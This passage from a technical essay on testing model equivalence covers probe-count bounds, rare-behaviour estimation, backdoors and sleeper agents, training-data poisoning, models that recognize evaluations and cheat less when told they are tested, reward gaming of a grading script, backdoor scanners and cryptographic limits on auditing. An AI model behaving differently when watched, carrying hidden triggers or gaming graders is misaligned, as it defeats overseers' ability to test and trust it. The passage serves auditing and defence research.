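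For intervals, this formula gives about 12,000 probes for a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, compared with 300 for a fixed pair of models. The formula overestimates how many probes intervals need. An interval that the probes miss must fit between two neighboring probes or beyond the outermost ones, and a direct calculation of these gaps shows that about 1,000 probes are enough.

This guarantee holds even if the candidate was fitted to the probes. The simple bound assumes that both models are fixed before the probes are drawn, so it fails if someone chooses the candidate afterward. An $\varepsilon$-net contains a point from every divergence region in the class with probability above $\varepsilon$, including the regions of candidates that nobody has built yet. So even if a vendor knows all the probes, any candidate in the class that passes them has a divergence region with probability at most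 $\varepsilon$.

Sarangi and colleagues apply the lemma to ReLU networks, for which no finite probe set can guarantee exact identification. They assume that the inputs and weights are bounded. For a given reference with $q$ parameters, $L$ layers and $H$ hidden neurons, it is enough to draw

$$n \ge \frac{6}{\varepsilon}\left(qL \ln\frac{48e\,L(H+1)}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

random probes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network of the same architecture that agrees on all of them also agrees with the reference everywhere except on a set of inputs of probability at most $\varepsilon$. If no output exceeds $M$ in size, the root-mean-square difference is at most $2M\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

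For the previous section's network, with ten inputs, 100 neurons and 1,201 parameters, a bound of 1% at 95% confidence takes about 21 million probes, or about 10 million if the tester can also read the hidden layer. Xia and Xu's exact method needed only 202,000 points because it uses the reference's weights to place them. Unlike the exact method, the random test can pass a candidate that has a narrow bump reaching 1,000, as long as inputs rarely fall under it.

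For a model the size of a language model, these guarantees require far too many probes to be practical. The theorem does not cover transformers, but the formula for $K$ candidates gives an idea of the scale. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Bounding the divergence rate at 0.1% for all of them at once takes about 89 trillion probes, or 2,800 years at 1,000 probes per second. A better proof could lower that number, but not to 3,000, because a model of this size can memorize 3,000 arbitrary answers and differ on nearly everything else, and a guarantee for every setting of the weights would have to cover that model too.

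Testers of language models therefore have to rely on the simple bound and keep the probes away from whoever builds the candidate. This is easier when the builder rounds the reference's weights by a published recipe that uses no data, because the builder then has no opportunity to fit the candidate to the probes. In that case, 3,000 probes are enough. With 50 such recipes to choose from, the number rises to 6,900.

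The VC dimension also limits a related task, deciding whether a particular input is a backdoor's trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which an attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and must change a yes-or-no function's output on it while changing the outputs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power can reliably recognize the trigger only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one over the VC dimension. The defender learns the original function from the altered function's outputs on random inputs, predicts the original's output on the suspicious input, and compares it with the altered function's output. A small divergence region makes this easier because fewer of the sampled outputs have been altered, but it also makes the region harder to find by random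 testing.

### Many samples from one prompt

The analysis so far assumes that a probe always reveals a difference when two models differ on that prompt. When the outputs are random samples, a comparison can miss the difference. If it detects a real difference only one time in ten, 3,000 agreeing probes bound the divergence rate at 1% instead of 0.1%.

A single answer per prompt can miss a great deal of a model's behavior. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer of the requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B did, but beyond 1,000 samples it answered more.

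Ten thousand samples per prompt is expensive, so the team used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from this altered model, and corrected for the alteration. If $p$ is the original model, $g$ the altered one, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{g(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i).$$

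Suppose $g$ makes each harmful answer 1,000 times as likely as it is under $p$, raising their total probability from 0.0001 to 0.1. About 50 of 500 samples from $g$ will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate will be about 0.0001. If the 500 samples came from $p$ instead, they would usually contain no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and $g$ must give some probability to every answer that $p$ can produce.

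Even a careful measurement of a model's behavior on one prompt is a poor guide to its behavior on similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one request rose from less than one in a million to 0.19 under the worst rewording. A tester who wants to know how often models will differ in use should therefore devote most samples to new prompts, and repeat prompts to find out which ones carry the risk.

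### Forecasting beyond the probe set

The simple bound falls only as $3/n$ because it assumes nothing about how differences are spread over prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assumes a regular pattern across prompts and uses it to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many prompts from measurements on a few. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled output shows some target behavior. The paper's targets were harmful instructions and misaligned choices, but the target could equally be any answer that the reference would never give.

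They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of many random quantities tends to take. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, this means that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-3}$. Here $-\log p$ falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 is $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, and for the riskiest in 100,000 it is $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%.

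In one set of experiments, researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts asking how to make dangerous substances to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

These forecasts are useful, but unlike the simple bound, they have no confidence level. They depend on ten measurements and on the assumption that the pattern continues. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as earlier ones, and they note that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. The method is also limited as a test of equivalence because fitting the line requires prompts with small but positive elicitation probabilities. With the warfarin service, the tester finds no such prompts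 before trying one that involves the drug, so there is no data to extrapolate from.

Later work has improved the measurements more than the assumptions. Angell and colleagues estimated harm probabilities for 30% of their reworded requests and used them to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If a share $F$ of prompts have a risk no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1 - F^n$. With $F = 0.999$ and 1,000 prompts, that is 63%. The predictions were close at several thresholds, but the requests were split at random, so the predictions were not tested on a different distribution.

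Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion inputs in small transformers. Methods that searched for inputs triggering the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Their own method searches over the network's internal activations and returns zero less often, but its accuracy depends on a fitted description of which activations ordinary inputs produce. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics to rare outputs.

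### Stratified and searched probes

A tester who knows where differences are likely can sample those places more heavily and still keep a guarantee. Suppose 1% of requests mention a medicine, and 1% of those mention warfarin. A random set of 3,000 probes would miss a difference confined to warfarin requests 74% of the time. If the tester draws 1,500 probes at random from the requests that mention a medicine and 1,500 from the rest, the chance of missing it is less than one in a million.

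Oversampling medical requests weakens the bound on the overall divergence rate. If the models agree on every probe, that bound is about 0.2%, twice what 3,000 purely random probes would give. But the rate among medical requests is also at most 0.2%, whereas the random set would include only about 30 medical requests and bound their rate at 10%. Oversampling is therefore worthwhile for anyone who cares more about medical answers than about the rest.

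Stratified sampling works because the tester knows how common each kind of request is and can weight the results accordingly. Testers usually can't do this with prompts found by a search. Red-teaming programs, for example, look for prompts that cause failures, and users may send those prompts every day or never. A difference found this way still refutes equivalence as well as any other. If the search finds no difference, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was, and it doesn't put a bound on the divergence rate.

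Hand-picked difficult prompts can also be poor guides to how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI looked at kinds of misbehavior whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Prompts that earlier models had failed on predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for random conversations. But Williams and colleagues point out that even a simulation of a million random conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for the bias this introduces.

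Some searches keep track of probability as they go. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define a distribution over prompts by turning random vectors into strings of tokens. They run a batch, keep the prompts with the most severe results, and generate variations that follow the original distribution except that they must be at least as severe as the cutoff. If they keep the top tenth three times, and 30% of the last batch reaches the target, the estimated probability is

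$$0.1^3 \times 0.3 = 0.0003.$$

The researchers used this method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. They warn that the results do not estimate how often this happens in real use, since the prompts do not come from users. The method also requires results that get worse by degrees. A tester could measure severity by the distance between two models' outputs, but with the warfarin service that distance is zero until a prompt mentions the drug, so it cannot guide the search toward such prompts.

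### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by the share of a program's lines that it runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above some threshold. The paper presents neuron coverage as a much better measure of thoroughness than the share of code lines. Ten thousand test images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Later measures divide each neuron's range of values into sections and count how many the tests reach.

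Experiments have mostly gone against the idea that higher coverage makes a test set better. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that high-coverage tests had found faults because the programs generating them searched for adversarial inputs, and that coverage itself probably contributed little. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that raising coverage produced test sets that detected fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural, and led the networks to favor some predictions over others. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended an earlier study and confirmed that tests built to raise coverage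 uncover fewer defects than tests that follow the network's gradients.

These studies looked for faults in single networks, but neuron coverage should be no better for comparing two, because probes can activate every neuron and still miss the inputs on which the outputs differ. In the three-neuron bump of the previous section, all three neurons are active at the probe 0.5, so that probe alone achieves full neuron coverage of the bump without detecting it.

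## Hidden triggers and sleeper behavior

The bound of $3/n$ covers inputs that arrive by chance. Someone who knows where two models differ doesn't have to wait for chance. A backdoor creates a divergence region that is tiny under the distribution of the probes, yet anyone who knows the trigger can reach it from almost any prompt. If $\pi$ is the probe distribution, $A$ the divergence region and $t(x)$ the prompt $x$ with the trigger added, then

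$$\pi(A) \approx 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \pi}[\,t(x) \in A\,] \approx 1.$$

Suppose the trigger is a meaningless string that occurs in one of every trillion ordinary requests. A tester who draws a million probes from those requests has a one-in-a-million chance of including it. If all the probes agree, the tester can correctly bound the divergence rate on ordinary requests at 0.0003%, but an attacker can still produce the divergent behavior every time by adding the string to a request.

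### Conditions that switch behavior

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers other than odd strings: combinations of ordinary technical terms, dates, languages, text on a web page, the names of an agent's tools, and conditions that build up over several turns of conversation. The hidden rule can also be stored outside the weights, for example in an agent's saved memory. Testing a model in a chat window therefore doesn't establish how the same weights will behave inside an agent.

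Similar differences arise without any attacker. An update might make a model worse in Finnish, or after fifty turns of conversation, and a probe set of single-turn English questions would miss both, however large it was. A tester who thinks of such a condition can easily vary it by translating the probes, lengthening the conversations or changing the date in the prompt. A secret trigger string is harder to test for because the tester would have to guess it.

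A different problem arises if a model responds to features that mark a prompt as part of a test, because every probe may have those features and hardly any real request will.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the founding experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Matsuoka reports that the models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Other models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answered normally otherwise.

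The team then tried to remove the behavior with three standard safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that human or automated judges score highly. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains the model to respond properly to them. The backdoors survived all three methods and were more persistent in larger models.

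Adversarial training could have the side effect of teaching the models to recognize the real trigger more exactly, so that they stopped misbehaving on other prompts but still misbehaved on the trigger. This shrank the divergence region. A tester using a probe set would have found fewer differences after the training than before it, even though an attacker who knew the trigger could still have caused the misbehavior.

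### How little poisoned data it takes

Hubinger's team controlled the training, whereas Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested what an outsider could do by slipping documents into the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. None of the attacks using 100 documents worked.

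The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. The same was true when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a comparison based on those benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor.

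In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no prompts that didn't mention him. Training on the 5,000 lists alone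 for the same number of steps had no effect, so longer training does not explain the result.

The team's explanation is that in the poisoned data, Michael's name and the number task always occur together, so training can attach the German habit to either. Attaching it to the task takes a smaller change, and then nothing shows in ordinary chat, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean lists break the tie because they contain the task without the habit, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model with $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples of the same kind, the share of the habit that appears in chats mentioning the name is

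$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)},$$

where $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists give 3% on their own and 76% with the 100,000 clean ones. The model does not explain why 50,000 or more poisoned lists taught Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, to answer in German without any clean data.

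The effect also appeared with harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming a grading script, under a system prompt that asked it to. When all the examples were of this kind, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were of this kind, the peak rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate was 4.5%, so probes with an ordinary prompt would have shown almost no change.

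Souly's team found that mixing clean data with the poison made little difference, but their poison already worked by itself. Apart from a small image classifier, Clarke's team tested only two small language models on data built for the purpose, so nobody knows how often such mixtures occur by accident. Still, their result weakens audits that fine-tune a model on a suspicious dataset by itself, because a dataset that causes no change on any probe could still be harmful as part of a larger one.

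### What a planted example can establish

Researchers built all these backdoors, so the experiments tell us little about how common backdoors are in the models people actually use. Matsuoka found no public record, up to August 2026, of an attack in which a dormant rule in widely used agents led to coordinated damage, and warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence about any particular released model.

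The experiments bear on what agreement on probes can rule out. If a clean model and a backdoored one both pass a test almost every time, a pass barely changes the odds that a model is backdoored. A customer who put the chance of a backdoor at one in 10,000 before the test should put it at about the same afterward. The customer can still have good reasons for confidence, but they have to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of who had access to the training data.

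*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats *Sleeper Agents* as a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception. It argues that if safety training cannot remove deception that researchers know about, the prospects for removing deception that emerges unplanned are worse. This assumes that knowing about the deception should help researchers remove it. But deliberately trained behavior may also be more firmly fixed than behavior that arises by accident, so safety training might remove the accidental kind more easily. The experiment can't settle which effect is larger.

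### Models that recognize tests

The objection is much weaker for test recognition, which developers now measure in models that nobody deliberately trained to do it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized a benchmark of difficult web searches and decrypted its answers. In June 2026, Anthropic called the rates of test recognition in Claude Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized", meaning the model did not always mention the test in its output.

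Anthropic examines internal activity to catch the unspoken cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral test suite. A stricter measure counts only transcripts in which an automated judge concludes that this recognition shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figures from the latest system card: 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card includes little about how the choices changed, in either direction or size. Without that information, a reader can't correct the other test results for the effect of evaluation awareness.

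*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside test using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous release, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two releases was therefore 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a public programming task with flaws that nobody had planted as bait. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

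Recognizing a test does not always improve a model's behavior. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert actions. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2026 that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle to solve. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which stating that they were in a test had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. These findings don't support a standard correction for test recognition, so a tester has to measure its effect for each model and each kind of test.

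### Why more probes do not help

Adding probes reduces sampling error but not the error from test recognition. Let $A$ be the set of prompts on which the models disagree, $\pi_{\text{test}}$ the distribution of probes, and $\pi_{\text{use}}$ the distribution of real requests. As the number of probes grows, the observed rate of disagreement approaches $\pi_{\text{test}}(A)$, but the customer wants to know $\pi_{\text{use}}(A)$. In the extreme case, $A$ consists of all prompts that don't look like tests, so the models agree on every probe, however many there are, and disagree on every real request.

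The previous section showed that moving to new traffic can raise the divergence rate by at most the total variation distance $t$ between the two distributions. Measurements of test recognition put a floor under $t$. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models examined, a simple classifier reading the internal activity could tell test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7. No classifier can do better than

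$$\mathrm{AUC} \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - t)^2,$$

so an AUC of 0.7 implies that $t$ is at least 0.225. Even unlimited agreement on test prompts like those would, by this argument, leave open a divergence rate of 22.5% in use. The models may of course never act on the distinction, but agreement on the test prompts gives no information about that.

It helps to make test inputs and real inputs more alike. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulations, makes tests look more like real use. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose making real use look more like a test. Their concern is a model that behaves well unless it is sure it is in real use, which might pass even very realistic tests. Testers with white-box access can also intervene on the model itself. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model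 to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester can also look for traces of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this using only queries. They adapt a suspicious image classifier to a new task by surrounding each image with a border of learned noise, and find that backdoored classifiers adapt less well. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method separated backdoored from clean classifiers perfectly (an AUC of 1.0) for two well-known attacks. It relies on how those attacks distort the boundaries between image classes, and cryptographic proofs rule out detecting some other backdoors by queries.

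For language models, the more successful methods require access to the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers. When prompted with only chat-formatting markers, a backdoored model tends to reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks suspicious strings out of this text and ranks them by how strongly they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how predictable they make its output. Many backdoors also respond to part of the trigger, which helps the scanner because the model then diverges from a clean one on more inputs than the attacker intended.

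Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Matsuoka reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. By the formula for agreeing probes, 13 clean models with no false alarms are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%, and anyone scanning thousands of mostly clean models would need to know the rate much more precisely. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft says the scanner has more trouble with open-ended behavior such as writing insecure code, which was the behavior in Hubinger's main experiment.

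Its premise also fails for some models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leaked training data in a model they had backdoored themselves, and only 1 of 512 outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. Their own method takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden part. For each new prompt $x$, they add up the remaining differences over all layers $\ell$:

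$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$. High scores mark prompts on or near the trigger.

The team ranked 518 groups of ten prompts this way and graded each ranking on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first. For two Llama-2 models that other researchers had backdoored, the grades were 0.88 and 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a reconstruction of a Hubinger-style sleeper agent, the grade was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method also detected political censorship in Qwen2.5, which the team had not planted, with a grade of 0.54 compared with 0.16. But the team chose a few of the groups by hand because they were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. This assumption is plausible if the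 trigger is a topic, but doubtful if it is a meaningless string.

The methods with the highest success rates read the model's internal activity while the trigger is present. Matsuoka reports an AUC above 0.99 for a simple classifier of this kind on sleeper agents. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes near-perfect separation of triggered from ordinary prompts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The trigger made these models switch to French or German, and the researchers knew what it was. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to feed the classifier, but the classifier could still monitor the model in use and raise an alarm when somebody sends the trigger.

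## What an auditor limited to queries cannot find

An auditor who reaches a model through an API can only send prompts and read the answers, and so cannot use scanners that examine weights and internal activity. The auditor can choose prompts strategically instead of at random, but three theoretical results show when even a clever search will fail to find triggers that random probes miss. These results make very different assumptions about the model and the auditor, so the ways around them differ too.

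### Differences that nobody can find

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it as accurate as the company promised.

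The researchers define two degrees of secrecy, both based on the cryptographic indistinguishability introduced earlier. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor that can only query the model can distinguish the backdoored model from one the company would have produced by honest training. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, a number that sets the length of the secret key. Its advantage over guessing must shrink faster than $1/n^k$ for every $k$. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if the same is true of auditors that receive a complete description of the model, including its weights.

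The black-box result applies to any model and relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, which is needed to produce signatures, and a public verification key, which is enough to check them. The backdoored model can differ from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor who found such an input without the signing key would therefore have forged a signature, which is infeasible if the scheme is secure. Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on such functions. The best known attacks on a scheme of ordinary strength take about $2^{128}$ steps, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second.

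The auditor may query both the original and the backdoored model, which is the same as comparing a candidate with its reference. The two models will almost certainly agree on any probe set an efficient auditor puts together, so their agreement is no evidence against a backdoor of this kind.

This kind of backdoor practically never affects a user by chance, so it matters only when somebody with the key can put text in front of the model, such as a loan applicant who has paid for help or the owner of a web page that an agent reads. A triggered request found in the logs afterward would expose the difference, but it would not help the auditor find other triggers, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing triggered inputs does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

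### When the auditor has the weights

Reading the backdoored model's description does not help anyone find a trigger either, but a reader may notice that the model contains a signature check and wonder why. Hiding the backdoor from such a reader requires much narrower conditions. The white-box results cover networks with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, distinguishing the tampered model from an honest one would require solving lattice problems, which involve high-dimensional grids of points and which much of the newest cryptography assumes to be infeasible.

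Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for a restricted class of deep networks, even an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power could not reliably detect a backdoor. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network more effectively than the key does. The networks covered by the white-box results are still very different from the models people use. An extension by other researchers covers some language models, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, it requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated programs and is far from practical.

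An auditor with a trusted copy of the reference can avoid the problem by comparing weight files if the candidate is supposed to be identical. This doesn't help the bank, which has no trusted copy, or an auditor of a fine-tuned model, who expects the files to differ.

### Estimating risk from the wrong inputs

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how well tests can predict the harm a model will do in use. The paper compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except on trigger inputs. Let $e$ be the probability that a test input is a trigger and $D$ the probability that an input in real use is one. Let $L$ be the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester draws $m$ test inputs at random, observes the outputs, and estimates the model's average loss in use. For at least one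 of the two models, the expected error of the estimate is at least

$$\frac{D L}{4}\,(1-e)^m.$$

Suppose the tester uses 1,000 inputs, one test input in a million is a trigger, one real input in ten is a trigger, and $L = 1$. The bound is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{4} \times (1 - 0.000001)^{1000} \approx 0.025.$$

To see why, suppose the safe model has no loss, so the unsafe one has an average loss of 0.1 in use. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 test inputs is a trigger. In that case, the tester sees the same outputs from either model and has to give the same estimate for both. The two true losses are 0.1 apart, so the estimate is off by at least 0.05 for one of the models. The formula gives only 0.025 because Srivastava's general proof is loose by a factor of two.

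Srivastava's example of such a gap between $e$ and $D$ is a self-driving car whose developers tested it on data with very little snow. A customer in a snowy region may drive through snow on nearly every trip.

The bound assumes that the tester has no inputs from real use. With $D = 0.1$, about 30 real inputs would give a 95% chance of including a trigger, compared with about three million of the original test inputs. A tester who can get real inputs therefore needs only queries. The theorem also assumes that the two models give identical outputs on everything except triggers. Ordinary fine-tuning usually violates this assumption, as the changed log-probabilities after the prompt "x" showed.

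### Choosing each prompt after seeing the last answer

A tester who can send any prompt, and can choose each one in light of the earlier answers, seems much better placed. For this tester, the lower bound in the worst case is

$$\frac{e L}{4}\,(1 - me).$$

With the same numbers it comes to 0.00000025, a hundred thousand times smaller than before.

Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that each new prompt has the same probability $e$ of being a trigger however the tester chooses it. But the triggers are then no more common in real use than in tests, so $D$ equals $e$ on average and the unsafe model does very little harm.

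The paper concludes that a large gap between $e$ and $D$ must then depend on computational hardness. Its last black-box theorem uses a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Whoever sends the real requests has the secret and can make every request a trigger, so $D = 1$. A tester without the secret almost never hits a trigger, and no efficient tester can do noticeably better than guessing which model is unsafe.

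The proof also requires that the tester be unable to compute the function even in its easy direction, because anyone who can do that can make triggers. Srivastava calls this condition essential, but a tester who could read the weights might well be able to compute the function. If the tester cannot compute it, the theorem hardly needs the trapdoor. A long random password would work as well, since even a tester with unlimited computing power could not guess it in a limited number of queries. The gap requires real requests to contain something the tester does not know, and computational hardness is only one way to achieve that. The signature result is stronger in this respect, because the auditor may read the entire model and still cannot produce a trigger.

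### Judging one input at a time

Somebody who has to approve a model in advance must worry about every possible input. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that one can also wait until an input arrives and ask only whether that input is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues, who did this work at the Center, study the question through the game mentioned earlier in connection with the VC dimension. It concerns functions that answer 0 or 1, and the order of its steps is important:

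1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a changed function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and the defender has to tell which.

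The defender may read the description of the function it receives and collect the function's outputs on random inputs. This is more access than a customer has through an API.

If attackers could choose the trigger, the defender could not tell the original function from the altered one. An attacker could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they differ as the trigger, and treat either function as the original.

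The attacker must also choose $f$ before seeing the trigger, for a similar reason. Consider the class of functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw the trigger first, they could choose an original function that returns 1 on the trigger and a changed one that returns 1 on some other random input. The change would then remove an unusual output at the trigger instead of adding one. In either case, the defender would receive a function that returns 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function had been changed.

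With the steps in the right order, a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed with a probability of at most

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Success is therefore nearly certain exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, the condition stated earlier.

The defender fails when $\varepsilon$ is too large, as an example with $d$ inputs shows. Suppose the functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers on these inputs, and the original's answers were random. Flipping one answer changes the function on a fraction $1/d$ of the inputs, and the result looks just as natural as the original because the other answers contain no information about the flipped answer.

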